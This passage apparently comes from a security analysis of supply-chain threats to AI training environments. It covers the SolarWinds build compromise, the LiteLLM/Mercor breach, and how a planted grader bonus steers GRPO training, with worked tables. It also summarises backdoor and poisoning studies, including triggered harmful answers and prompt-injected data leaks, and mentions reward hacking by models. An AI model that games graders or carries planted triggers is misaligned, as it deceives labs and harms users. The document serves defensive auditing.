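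Most of SUNSPOT's precautions were against build errors, because a failed build would have made SolarWinds' developers investigate. Before replacing the file, SUNSPOT compared the original's digest with a stored value. CrowdStrike thinks this was to make sure the attackers' version would still be compatible. If a developer had since edited the file, the digests would have differed and SUNSPOT would have left the build alone. It also checked that the replacement file was intact. The attackers switched off compiler warnings around their code to keep it out of the build logs. They also included a way to stop SUNSPOT that let it finish any replacement in progress first.

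A code review would not have revealed this. Meyers told NPR that the attackers knew software companies usually audit their code before a build, so they made the switch after the audit. To catch it by reading source code, someone would have had to open the right file on the build server while the compiler was running.

The finished product did not show where the change had happened either. In a December 2020 filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), SolarWinds told investors that its source repository did not contain the malicious code. Later that month, The Hacker News (2020) quoted the security company ReversingLabs as saying that the attackers had "directly modified" the source code of the affected library, which was true of the copy that the compiler read. A changed source file compiles to the same result whether or not the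 change is saved to a repository, so investigators had to examine the build server to find out how the backdoor got in.

### What SUNBURST did in customers' networks

SUNBURST had almost 4,000 lines of code, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*. The attackers used names in it that matched those in SolarWinds' own code, and had one of Orion's routine background jobs start it. It ran alongside that job, so Orion kept working normally.

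FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first detailed public account of the attack, reports that the SUNBURST backdoor did nothing for its first 12 to 14 days on a server. It then checked where it was running, and stayed inactive if it found certain security tools or if the network's name suggested a test network or SolarWinds itself. A customer who tried the update on a test network for a week would have seen nothing wrong, and neither would SolarWinds' own staff.

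If the checks passed, SUNBURST contacted the attackers through an internet address that encoded the name of the victim's network, so they could decide whether they were interested. One kind of reply shut the backdoor down permanently, and another directed it to a server from which the attackers could run programs, write and delete files, change system settings and restart machines. SUNBURST disguised its messages as the usage data that Orion normally sends. Once the attackers could log in with legitimate credentials, they routinely removed their backdoors.

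Far fewer organisations were broken into than received the update. Up to 18,000 customers, just over half of Orion's users, downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimated in May 2021 that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds found signs of contact with the attackers' server in only a very small proportion of the rest. The company had an interest in a low figure, but the government's count was similar. CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* reports that a White House official spoke of about 100 private organisations and nine federal agencies.

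SUNBURST gave the attackers a way into a network, which they then had to use. A grader with planted reward logic would affect training every time it scored an attempt, without further action by the attacker, at every lab that trained on the environment. The attacker could not easily spare the labs that were of no interest. Cutting off internet access would not stop the altered grader, which only has to return a number to the training software. Cutting off access stopped SUNBURST because that backdoor needed instructions from outside.

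### What the signature proved

SolarWinds digitally signed its updates. To sign a file, a company computes the file's digest and processes it with a secret key. Customers can then check the result with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with access to the secret key signed the file, and nobody has changed it since.

The poisoned updates passed this check. FireEye found an infected library with a valid SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020. Microsoft inferred from the signature that the attackers had inserted their code before the final stages of the build, which include signing. SolarWinds' system then signed the backdoor along with the rest of the file. If the attackers had altered the library after signing, its digest would have changed and the check would have failed.

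The valid signature made the attack more effective. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* (2020) describes organisations being misled into thinking the program was behaving as expected. According to My TechDecisions' *How IT Leaders Can Protect Against Supply Chain Compromises*, David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation pointed out that two standard pieces of security advice had failed. Installing only signed software did not help because the compromised update was signed, and installing updates promptly did harm because that update contained the malicious code.

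A signature therefore shows who shipped a file, but not whether they intended to ship its contents. SolarWinds signed malicious code unknowingly and Jia Tan did so knowingly, but customers who checked the signatures found them valid in both cases.

Signatures would still help a lab detect an environment image that someone had replaced in the vendor's registry after signing, because the lab's check would fail. But an image altered during the build would arrive with a valid signature. The list of components proposed for OpenEnv images would not necessarily reveal the change, because the names and versions can be accurate even if someone has modified a component. A provenance record written by the compromised build machine might not reveal it either. The record could correctly state the source, the machine and the time of the build even if the image did not match the source.

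Detecting this kind of tampering requires comparing the artefact with its source. The Linux Foundation calls reproducible builds "the primary way" to gain confidence that the two match. A second build provides independent evidence only if it runs on a machine the attacker does not control, because two builds on the same compromised server could produce identical backdoored images. SolarWinds later began to build its software in three separate environments and compare the results.

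### Where an environment could change after review

No public report describes an attack like SUNSPOT on an environment pipeline, so this comparison is an inference from how such pipelines work. There are at least three stages where the code that runs could differ from the code someone reviewed.

| Stage | What a reviewer of the source sees | What runs in training |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's image build | The approved task files and the recipe for the image | The test script, with whatever programs and packages the build machine put in the image |
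| The lab's conversion | The vendor's task files and the lab's conversion script | The converted image, which the vendor's signature no longer covers |
| The service that computes rewards | The grader's code in a repository | Whatever version the server is running at that moment |

The vendor's image build is the closest parallel to the build of Orion. In the leap-year example, the recipe installs a program that runs the tests and reports which ones passed. An intruder on the build machine could replace that program during the build. A reviewer who opened the task folder would still find the correct recipe and the correct test for 29 February. The usual quality check might also succeed, if the altered program still rejected the broken library and accepted the reference repair. But the altered program could report a pass for other attempts that had failed.

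This might be easier than altering Orion. SUNSPOT replaced one file in one product, and would have stopped working if a SolarWinds developer had edited that file. Many otherwise different environments use the same test program, so one altered copy could affect thousands of tasks. Build errors would also probably attract less attention. SolarWinds' developers would have investigated a failed build of Orion, but a vendor that builds thousands of images from recipes written by a language model, as SWE-rebench does, is likely to see failures regularly.

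The intruder might also need less time. SUNSPOT had to stay on the server because each new version of Orion required another build. A vendor may build an image once and sell it for months, so one altered build could be enough. Cleaning the build machine afterwards would not repair the images customers already had.

If the lab's conversion step only repackages an image so that containers start faster, the files inside should be identical before and after. The lab can check this automatically, preferably on a different machine from the one that does the conversion. SolarWinds had no equally simple test, because compiled code can't be compared directly with its source.

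The check becomes harder if the lab also converts tasks into its own format. Suppose the vendor's grader reports how many tests passed, and the lab's script turns this into a reward between 0 and 1. The grading files are then supposed to change, so a difference doesn't by itself show tampering, and someone has to decide whether each difference is correct. Reviewers of xz's release archives had the same difficulty. Reading the conversion script would not reveal a change made by someone who controlled the machine running it.

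A lab can also run its graders on separate servers, for instance to keep them out of the model's reach or because a judging model needs its own hardware. The training software sends each attempt to the server and receives a score. Anyone who can change the program on that server can change the reward without touching the task, the image or the repository, and can later restore the original program.

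A temporary change to a reward service would leave less evidence than the SolarWinds attack did. SUNSPOT restored the source file after each build, but the infected library remained in thousands of installations, where FireEye could eventually examine it. If somebody altered a reward service for a week and then restored it, the lab might have only the recorded scores and the trained model to work from. It could discover the change by rescoring some of the old attempts, if it had kept them and had a trustworthy copy of the grader.

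### Reading a grader where it runs

The comparison with SolarWinds is weakest for the grader itself, which is often a short script in Python or a similar language. A compiled product runs without its source code, so SUNSPOT needed the altered file to exist only until the compiler had read it. A Python script normally has no separate build step, and the container reads it when the grader runs. An altered script therefore has to be in the container at that moment, and a lab engineer can open it there.

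This makes inspection far easier. FireEye had to decompile Orion, reconstructing readable code from the compiled product, before it could tell SolarWinds what was wrong. Microsoft said that even the decompiled code of the infected library looked normal at first glance. By contrast, the grader for the date library might be a few dozen lines long, and a lab could automatically compare it with the version its reviewers had approved.

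Reading the script can also reveal behavior that a trial run doesn't. Because SUNBURST waited two weeks before acting, anyone who only installed Orion and watched it would have been misled, but the wait was visible in the code. Likewise, someone who reads a grader can see whether the score depends on the date, the machine or anything else unrelated to the task.

But a short grader is easier to inspect only if the reader recognises the problem. SUNBURST needed thousands of lines because it had to hide, communicate with its operators and carry out their commands. Changing a reward could take one line, or one wrong entry in a table of dates. An automatic comparison with the approved version would detect a change an intruder made after the review, but not one a dishonest contributor made before it, because the approved version would contain that change too.

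Even a readable grader relies on other programs in the image, and some of these are compiled and therefore hard to inspect, as Orion was. The lab can narrow the search by automatically checking which files from public packages match the publisher's copy, but this would not reveal a package that was already malicious when it was published.

Other files are created only during the build, such as a library that the build machine compiles to suit the image, and may have no published copy to compare with. To check them, the lab would have to rebuild the image from source on its own machine and explain any differences. Some differences would be harmless, since an ordinary build can record the time or download a newer version of a package.

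A grader that runs on the vendor's server and returns only scores would be even harder to check, because the lab could not open the script or examine the programs around it. The lab could send attempts whose correct scores it already knows, but the results would show only how the service graded those attempts at that time. The vendor could supply the source code for review, but the lab would still need evidence that the server was running that code.

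## LiteLLM and Mercor: an attack that reached the labs' data supplier through a dependency

Mercor, one of the large companies that sell training data and environments to AI labs, confirmed in spring 2026 that it had suffered a breach linked to LiteLLM, a third-party library. The attackers had reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. The xz and SolarWinds attackers each tampered with one product and waited for people to install it. The LiteLLM attackers used credentials from one compromise to carry out the next, starting two suppliers away from Mercor.

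The Mercor breach is the closest public case to an attack on an environment vendor. But the reports describe theft, and an attacker who wanted to change what a model learns would have to do more than steal data.

### From the scanner to the publishing token

Many software projects run Trivy automatically before each release. Aqua Security (2026), which maintains Trivy, reports that attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated GitHub workflows in late February 2026. Trend Micro reports that they took an access token, which works like a password for programs. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and began to replace its credentials, but it did not revoke them all at once. The company explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that the replacement took a few days, and that the attackers could have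 used a token that still worked to read the new credentials as Aqua issued them.

On 19 March the attackers used credentials that were still valid to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy on GitHub's build service, to malicious code. A project set to use an older version could therefore receive the malicious code. Researchers attribute the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025.

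LiteLLM's release pipeline ran Trivy too. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses that together let the scanner expose the project's publishing credentials. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version. Tests, security scans and publishing all shared one environment. The publishing credentials were stored there as long-lived secrets, so any program running in that environment could read them, including a scanner that had no need for them. Dholakia and Jaff present this account as their current understanding. *Incident Report* (2026), from the Python package index PyPI, also traces the exposed token to Trivy.

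The token let the attackers upload packages to PyPI under LiteLLM's name without using the project's release process. They published version 1.82.7 on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. As with xz, the published packages contained code that was missing from the public repository, according to researchers quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded one of LiteLLM's files. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware ran even if no program used LiteLLM.

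The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys for other servers and any secrets it found in the machine's settings. It then encrypted this data and sent it to an address resembling LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

### Two and a half hours online

Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. PyPI's report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads.

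PyPI's figure is the most credible, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and other evidence fits its timeline. FutureSearch, the company whose researcher first raised the alarm, logged a fresh download at 11:58 UTC that still contained the malware. That was 79 minutes after the first upload, so the shorter estimates can't be right. PyPI says it received its first report at the same time. Its figure puts the start of the quarantine at about 13:11 UTC. LiteLLM's advice to users is more cautious than its estimate of 40 minutes, since it treats anyone who installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 UTC as possibly affected.

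SOCRadar, a security company, reports that an analysis published in August 2026 describes the LiteLLM release as the last stage of five days of credential theft that started with Trivy, and maps exposure across more than 2,500 organisations. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports a similar count from the security company Hudson Rock, which linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. A company's presence in such an archive suggests that attackers obtained some of its data, but not that they used it.

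### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2 April 2026). The company said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating. It did not say which systems the intruders had entered or what they had taken.

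Lapsus$, an extortion gang known for stealing logins, claimed to hold as much as 4 TB of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to contain Mercor's Slack messages, records from an internal ticketing system and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody had independently verified the extent or authenticity of the data, and that Mercor did not confirm a connection between the breach and the gang's claims.

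TeamPCP put the malware in LiteLLM, but it is unclear how Lapsus$ got Mercor's data. Nolan cites researchers at the security company Wiz who believe the two groups had recently begun working together, which would explain it. Lapsus$ could also have got in another way.

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other large labs were reconsidering theirs, according to a WIRED report summarised in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. Mercor's spokesperson would not say whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data. According to unconfirmed reports at the time, the intruders might have obtained datasets used by some customers and information about those customers' secret AI projects. Mercor is not known to have published the results of its investigation, so it is still unclear whether labs' data left the company.

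Even less is known about whether anyone changed the data. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* says the attack "could have compromised data integrity" but offers no evidence that it did. Nobody has publicly reported an altered task or grader at Mercor, and neither Mercor nor any of its customers is known to have ruled out tampering.

Investigators find out what thieves took by looking at records of logins and outgoing traffic. To find out whether somebody changed a grader, they would have to compare the vendor's current files with copies the intruder could not have reached, such as those a lab had downloaded before 24 March. Even a thorough investigation of the theft could therefore miss a changed grader.

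### What a thief would have, and what would be missing

Banerjee and Aarne argue in *AI Integrity* (2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that confidentiality is getting more attention in AI security but integrity gets too little. The two are connected, because stolen information and credentials can help an attacker tamper with a system later. The LiteLLM attackers stole a token and then used it to publish altered software, and the SolarWinds intruders gathered information before they altered Orion.

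Suppose Lapsus$ has everything it claims, and a second attacker buys the data to change what a lab's model learns. The last row of the table involves credentials that Lapsus$ has not claimed to have, but the LiteLLM malware was designed to steal credentials of that kind.

| Stolen material | What it would give the second attacker | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of graders | Knowledge of how tasks compute rewards and which libraries they share | Permission to change the code |
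| Internal messages and tickets | Knowledge of which lab ordered which project and who reviews it | The same permission, and some assurance that the information is still current |
| Contractors' records | Details that could help in posing as a real contractor | An assignment to a relevant project |
| A login for the repository or image registry | The ability to replace a grader or an image | A login that still works, and a lab that collects the new version |

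Someone who reads a grader can find mistakes in it. If the leap-year test checks only the year 2024, a reader will see that a repair written for that one year would pass. But reading the test doesn't change the lab's copy, so the model gets the same rewards as before. Source code helps a competitor far more directly, because the competitor can immediately train its own model on the stolen tasks.

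A working login is much more dangerous, as the attack on LiteLLM's developers showed. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers used a compromised GitHub account to close the public discussion of the malware, deface 15 of the organisation's repositories and wipe 182 personal ones. They also made 70 private repositories public. These changes were conspicuous, but an account with similar write access at a vendor could let someone edit a test.

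Victims normally replace their credentials after a breach, which closes this route if they replace all of them. Aqua tried to do so, but the attackers came back on 19 March. Mercor has not said publicly which credentials it lost or replaced.

Even with a valid login, the second attacker would have to change a task before delivery or get the lab to accept a new version, because they could not alter environments the lab had already downloaded. The change would also have to pass any checks the vendor and the lab run.

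### Several labs behind one supplier

Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, competitors that guard their training plans closely. An exclusive contract stops a vendor from selling one lab's environment to another, but may still let it keep both labs' projects in the same repository, chat system and database. A single intrusion could therefore expose all three labs' confidential work, even if they shared no environments.

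An intruder who wanted to alter rewards would benefit in a similar way, because they could change a grading library that several labs' exclusive environments all use instead of changing the environments one by one.

Sharing a vendor mainly raises the chance that several labs are affected at once. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that any given vendor has a 5 per cent chance of a serious intrusion in a year. If three labs use different vendors and the intrusions are independent, the chance that all three labs are affected in the same year is 1 in 8,000. If they share one vendor, it is 1 in 20. The expected number of affected labs is 0.15 a year in both cases. Sharing probably also raises the 5 per cent, because a vendor that holds three labs' secrets is a more attractive target than one that holds a single lab's.

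Using many vendors doesn't solve the problem. If a lab buys from ten vendors, each with the same 5 per cent risk of an intrusion during the year, the chance that at least one suffers an intrusion is about 40 per cent. The damage from each intrusion is likely to be smaller, but the lab has to check ten companies instead of one.

The same three labs also appear to share a supplier for security testing, as well as one for training data. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes incidents at all three that reportedly involved one company. The incidents concerned the containment of AI models during security evaluations, not tampering with training material.

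### Why a small vendor may be the weakest point

Mercor was valued at $10 billion and could afford outside investigators. Most environment startups are far smaller and probably have few or no full-time security employees. But a small company may use as much outside software as a large one, or even more, because installing a package takes less work than writing the same functions.

Environment vendors also have a particular reason to use software like LiteLLM. To adjust a task's difficulty, they need to run many attempts, often with models from several companies, and LiteLLM lets one program call all of them. A vendor could also have installed it without choosing to, as a dependency of another tool. SOCRadar lists several popular tools for building and monitoring AI agents that depended on LiteLLM, including CrewAI, OpenHands and MLflow. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend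 on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions.

The malware could have ended up in the environments themselves. LiteLLM warned users who had built a container image during the attack that the image might include a malicious version. An environment vendor with such an image could have delivered it to a lab weeks after PyPI removed the package. If the image contained version 1.82.8, the malware would run whenever an attempt or a grader started Python. A container without internet access or useful credentials would limit the damage, since this malware had to find secrets and send them out.

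A different payload in the same library could change rewards. When a judging model scores an attempt, the grader may use a library such as LiteLLM to send the attempt to the judge and return the verdict. An altered library could return a different verdict even if the judge prompt and the grader's own code were unchanged since reviewers approved them. TeamPCP's malware did not do this, but the attackers could have chosen a payload that did, because they could run any code they wanted inside the library.

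After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers separated the stages of their pipeline and moved away from long-lived credentials. Attackers compromised the project again on 21 October. This time, the company wrote in LiteLLM (2026), "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0, so the signature was genuine, as with SolarWinds. PyPI offered the package for 1 hour and 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security. The attack also reached LiteLLM's public container images, which had been safe in March, so a vendor that had switched to them as a precaution could have been exposed. Few labs would know whether their vendors had installed either malicious release unless the vendors told them.

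### Whether credential thieves would change a reward

A reasonable objection is that criminals like these want money and would gain little by altering rewards. They can sell stolen credentials or demand a ransom at once, and TeamPCP has publicly announced plans to work with extortion groups, according to Nolan. Planted reward logic might take months to affect a released model, if it worked at all, and has no obvious buyer. Banerjee and Aarne list states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as the main actors who might tamper with AI systems, but not criminal gangs. This omission fits their account of the more serious attacks, in which the model itself goes on to serve the attacker's interests, because a gang that wants money quickly has little use for such a model.

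The objection is a good reason to think that nobody altered Mercor's graders in March, but a weaker reason to think that the stolen material is harmless, because the thieves can sell it to someone with other aims. A state that wanted to influence a model might find it cheaper to buy a working login from a gang than to break into a vendor. Banerjee and Aarne expect the incentive to tamper with AI systems to grow as governments rely on them more.

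The attackers also had motives besides money. Help Net Security cites researchers who found that TeamPCP had deployed a program that wiped machines in Iran, which earns nothing. Other people tamper with training material without expecting payment. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that later became part of the training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The text let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. Pliny changed material that anyone could contribute to and did not touch a grader, so the case is better evidence that people are willing to tamper than that they can break into a vendor.

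An extortionist could also make money from the fear of alteration without altering anything. A gang that had gained access to a vendor's repository could falsely claim to have changed a few graders among thousands and offer to name them for a price. The claim would be easy to make, but the vendor and its customers would have to check every file to disprove it. No such demand has been reported at Mercor.

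## How a changed reward changes a model, and what the attacker cannot control

A software backdoor needs only a computer that executes it. The malware in the second poisoned release of LiteLLM, for example, ran every time Python started. Planted reward logic runs inside the grader, but the attacker's target is the model, which has to learn the rewarded behaviour over many attempts in a training process that somebody else designs and runs. In group-relative training, a common way of turning scores into changes to a model, the same small bonus can determine most of what the model learns from a task or have no effect.

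### From a score to an update

GRPO, the best-known group-relative method, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to do mathematics. The training software has the model attempt the same task several times, usually 8 or 16, and turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards are spread around their mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, so the model receives no information about which part earned it.

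The model learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Bay and Yearick (2026) call such groups silent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 maths problems, they estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be silent. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the strength of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, so the model learns most from a group split evenly between passes and failures.

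DAPO, a variant of GRPO, still divides by the standard deviation but discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, because dividing distorts the weight of different tasks. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard deviation is small when nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger. This distortion matters a great deal for a planted bonus.

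### A style marker worth a tenth of a point

Suppose someone edits the grader for the date library so that a successful repair earns a reward of 1.1 instead of 1 if its code comments end with a full stop. Ending comments this way is harmless, and the model already does it some of the time. The table shows what happens in two groups of eight attempts, one in which half fail and one in which all pass.

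| Group | Attempts | Reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half fail | 4 failures | 0 | −1.00 | −0.525 |
| Half fail | 2 plain passes | 1 | +0.90 | +0.475 |
| Half fail | 2 passes with the marker | 1.1 | +1.09 | +0.575 |
| All pass | 4 plain passes | 1 | −1 | −0.05 |
| All pass | 4 passes with the marker | 1.1 | +1 | +0.05 |

In the first group the mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation about 0.526. The model mostly learns to repair the library, because the gap between failing and passing is ten times the gap between the two kinds of pass. Both kinds of pass become more likely, marked passes slightly more so.

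In the second group the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Without the bonus, the group would have produced no training signal. With it, GRPO pushes the model away from the four correct repairs whose comments lack full stops as hard as it would normally push it away from failures. If the lab doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the same bonus produces advantages of only −0.05 and +0.05.

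The size of the bonus hardly matters in the second group. A bonus of 0.01 would shrink the standard deviation to 0.005, and the advantages would again be −1 and +1. The formula in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, includes a small constant that prevents division by zero but also weakens the effect of very small bonuses. If the constant were 0.0001, a bonus of 0.01 would still give advantages of about ±0.98.

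A fixed bonus therefore has more influence as the model masters the task. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of passing, all eight attempts pass in only 0.4 per cent of groups. At 90 per cent, all eight pass in 43 per cent of groups. Vendors try to avoid tasks that are too easy, but a task that was hard at the start of a training run may be easy by the end.

### What an auditor should measure

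An auditor who watches average rewards would probably miss the marker, because it raises the mean only from 0.5 to 0.525 in the first group and from 1 to 1.05 in the second. The auditor would learn more by judging the attempts independently and then comparing the rewards of equally good ones. All correct repairs of the date library should earn the same reward, so any difference in their rewards needs an explanation.

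The auditor should then convert the gap into advantages using the lab's own training settings, since the same gap of 0.1 can produce very different advantages under different settings. Groups in which every attempt passes the tests are the best place to start. All attempts in such a group should get the same reward, and therefore zero advantage. If their rewards differ, the grader is rewarding something other than passing the tests.

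This works when the planted logic adds a visible bonus. It doesn't work if the grader returns only 0 or 1 and sometimes gives a 1 to a wrong answer, because the wrong answer then looks like any other pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides the score. It proves that no analysis of the training records alone can detect these grading errors in general. The records contain prompts, attempts and scores, and they would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct, so more data from the same grader doesn't help.

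A model's average reward can rise while it gives fewer correct answers. Suppose the grader accepts 60 per cent of attempts at first and 80 per cent later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 10 to 40 per cent. The average reward has risen by a third, but correct answers have fallen from 54 to 48 per cent of attempts.

The auditor therefore needs correctness labels from a source that doesn't depend on the grader, such as an expert or a separately written set of tests. A random sample can be enough. If 2 per cent of accepted attempts are wrong, checking 150 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Moya and colleagues also used such labels to correct the training, which reduced wrongly accepted answers and increased correct ones in their experiments, including one with a language model.

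Finding an error doesn't show that anybody planted it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) treats grader errors as noise and corrects for the rates at which a grader passes wrong answers and fails right ones. An auditor could not tell from those two rates whether the mistakes are scattered or all favour the same habit, so the auditor should also look at what the wrongly rewarded attempts have in common.

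### What the poisoning experiments changed

Several groups of researchers have poisoned reinforcement learning or the material around it. The attacks described below change the tasks, the model's surroundings, or the records that training uses, but none of them edits a grader's code.

*Backdoors in RLVR* describes the attack closest to what a dishonest contributor could do. The attacker adds 200 tasks to the training set, about 2 per cent of the total, and can't alter the grader. Each added task combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request so that the model loses its reward if it refuses the request. The grader still checks only the answer to the ordinary problem, and checks it correctly.

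The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on maths. When the trigger was present, its rate of harmful answers rose from 13.9 to 67.1 per cent. After training on clean tasks alone, the rate was 15.6 per cent. Four other models with 3 to 14 billion parameters ended between 64 and 76 per cent. The poisoned Qwen model did as well on general benchmarks as the cleanly trained one, and almost as well on safety tests without the trigger. The planted reward logic took the form of task content, so a reviewer who read only the grading code would have found nothing wrong.

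In *Malice in Agentland*, a stronger "teacher" model works in an environment where the attacker controls a tool or some web pages. Instructions hidden in the tool or pages make the teacher leak user data. A smaller "student" model then learns by imitating the teacher's recorded attempts, not from a reward. With 5 per cent of the examples poisoned, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B leaked data in every triggered test of a customer-service benchmark. With 2.3 per cent, one based on Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 92 per cent of tests on a web-browsing benchmark. Before the poisoned training, the students had already followed the same hidden instructions in 17 and 41 per cent of tests. The result is relevant to vendors because labs reportedly also use successful attempts as training examples.

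In *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker supplies an opponent for a game-playing agent to practise against. The opponent makes only legal moves. Occasionally it plays a particular sequence, and if the agent responds as the attacker wants, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. The agent therefore gets more reward for the desired response, even though the scoring rules stay the same.

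In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu and colleagues poisoned 3 per cent of the training experience in two-player Atari games. The agent's average score fell by 80 per cent, and the triggered actions succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at their peak, according to the conference abstract. A simulated customer in an office environment could play a similar role to the opponent in these games, although the experiments did not involve language models.

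Other attacks on game-playing agents do change rewards, but after the environment has produced them. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea) describes an attacker who rewrites the rewards and observations from each completed game before the agent learns from them. The attack needed to poison less than 0.05 per cent of the training data, but it requires control of the victim's training process, which a vendor wouldn't normally have.

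SleeperNets and an older attack called TrojDRL can also produce implausible rewards. In one game where rewards should lie between 0 and 1, they produced values as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple range check would catch these values. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the same researchers, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, kept all rewards within the permitted range and found that these attacks mostly failed. On the game Frogger, for instance, SleeperNets succeeded 0 per cent of the time and TrojDRL 4 per cent.

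Their new attack, which also falsifies the record of the agent's actions, reached a 100 per cent success rate on Frogger and Pacman while poisoning 0.3 per cent of time steps. Without the falsified actions, its success rate in a network-defence simulation dropped from about 93 per cent to below 5 per cent.

| Study | What the attacker changes | Model | Poisoned share | Attack success | What happens to the reward |
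|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Backdoors in RLVR* | Tasks in the training set | Qwen2.5-7B on maths | 200 tasks, about 2% | 67.1%, up from 13.9% | An unaltered grader pays for harmful answers |
| *Malice in Agentland* | A tool's output or web pages | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 5% and 2.3% | 100% and about 92% | The student learns by imitation, without a reward |
| Liu and colleagues | The moves of a supplied opponent | Atari game-playing agents | 3% | Above 90% at its peak | The rules are unaltered, but the opponent loses on purpose |
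| Rathbun and colleagues | Stored observations, actions and rewards | Game-playing agents (Frogger and Pacman) | 0.3% of time steps | 100% | The attacker rewrites it within the permitted range |

A dishonest grader can still do harm in the tasks that vendors sell if its scores stay between 0 and 1, even though the older attacks failed under a range limit. Rathbun and colleagues' argument involves games that give rewards at every step, where a single altered reward can't compensate an agent for giving up a long series of later ones. An attempt at the date library gets one reward at the end, so the grader decides the whole score and there are no later rewards to outweigh it.

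Reward hacking is the best evidence that a model would learn from an altered grader. Moya and colleagues describe earlier work in which models were supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Many learned to list each example's label instead, because the grader also accepted that. Training rewards an output the same way whether the grader's flaw is accidental or deliberate, so a planted flaw of the same kind should have the same effect. The evidence doesn't establish whether an attacker could choose a behaviour in advance and get it into a lab's finished model.

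### The behaviour has to appear first

GRPO can reward only what the model does. If 1 per cent of attempts show a behaviour, about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain it. If one attempt in 10,000 shows it, fewer than one group in 1,000 contains it, and the planted logic has nothing to reward in the others.

A contributor who had written ten tasks could reward only 400 attempts, assuming eight attempts at each task and five passes through the data, as in *Backdoors in RLVR*. A behaviour with a frequency of 1 per cent would appear about four times, and one with a frequency of one in 10,000 would probably never appear. Comments that end with a full stop are common enough to reward from the start of training, but a repair of the date library that also steals passwords is too rare.

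But once a rare behaviour appears, GRPO can reinforce it strongly. If one of eight passing attempts earns the bonus, its advantage is about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the update would be about two-thirds as strong as if four had earned it.

Moya and colleagues show how an unwanted behaviour can then feed its own growth. They divide attempts into correct answers (G), wrong answers that the grader accepts (H) and rejected answers (N). For each kind, the vector s gives the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that kind more likely. In their idealised model of training, the share q of wrong answers among the accepted ones grows whenever

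(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

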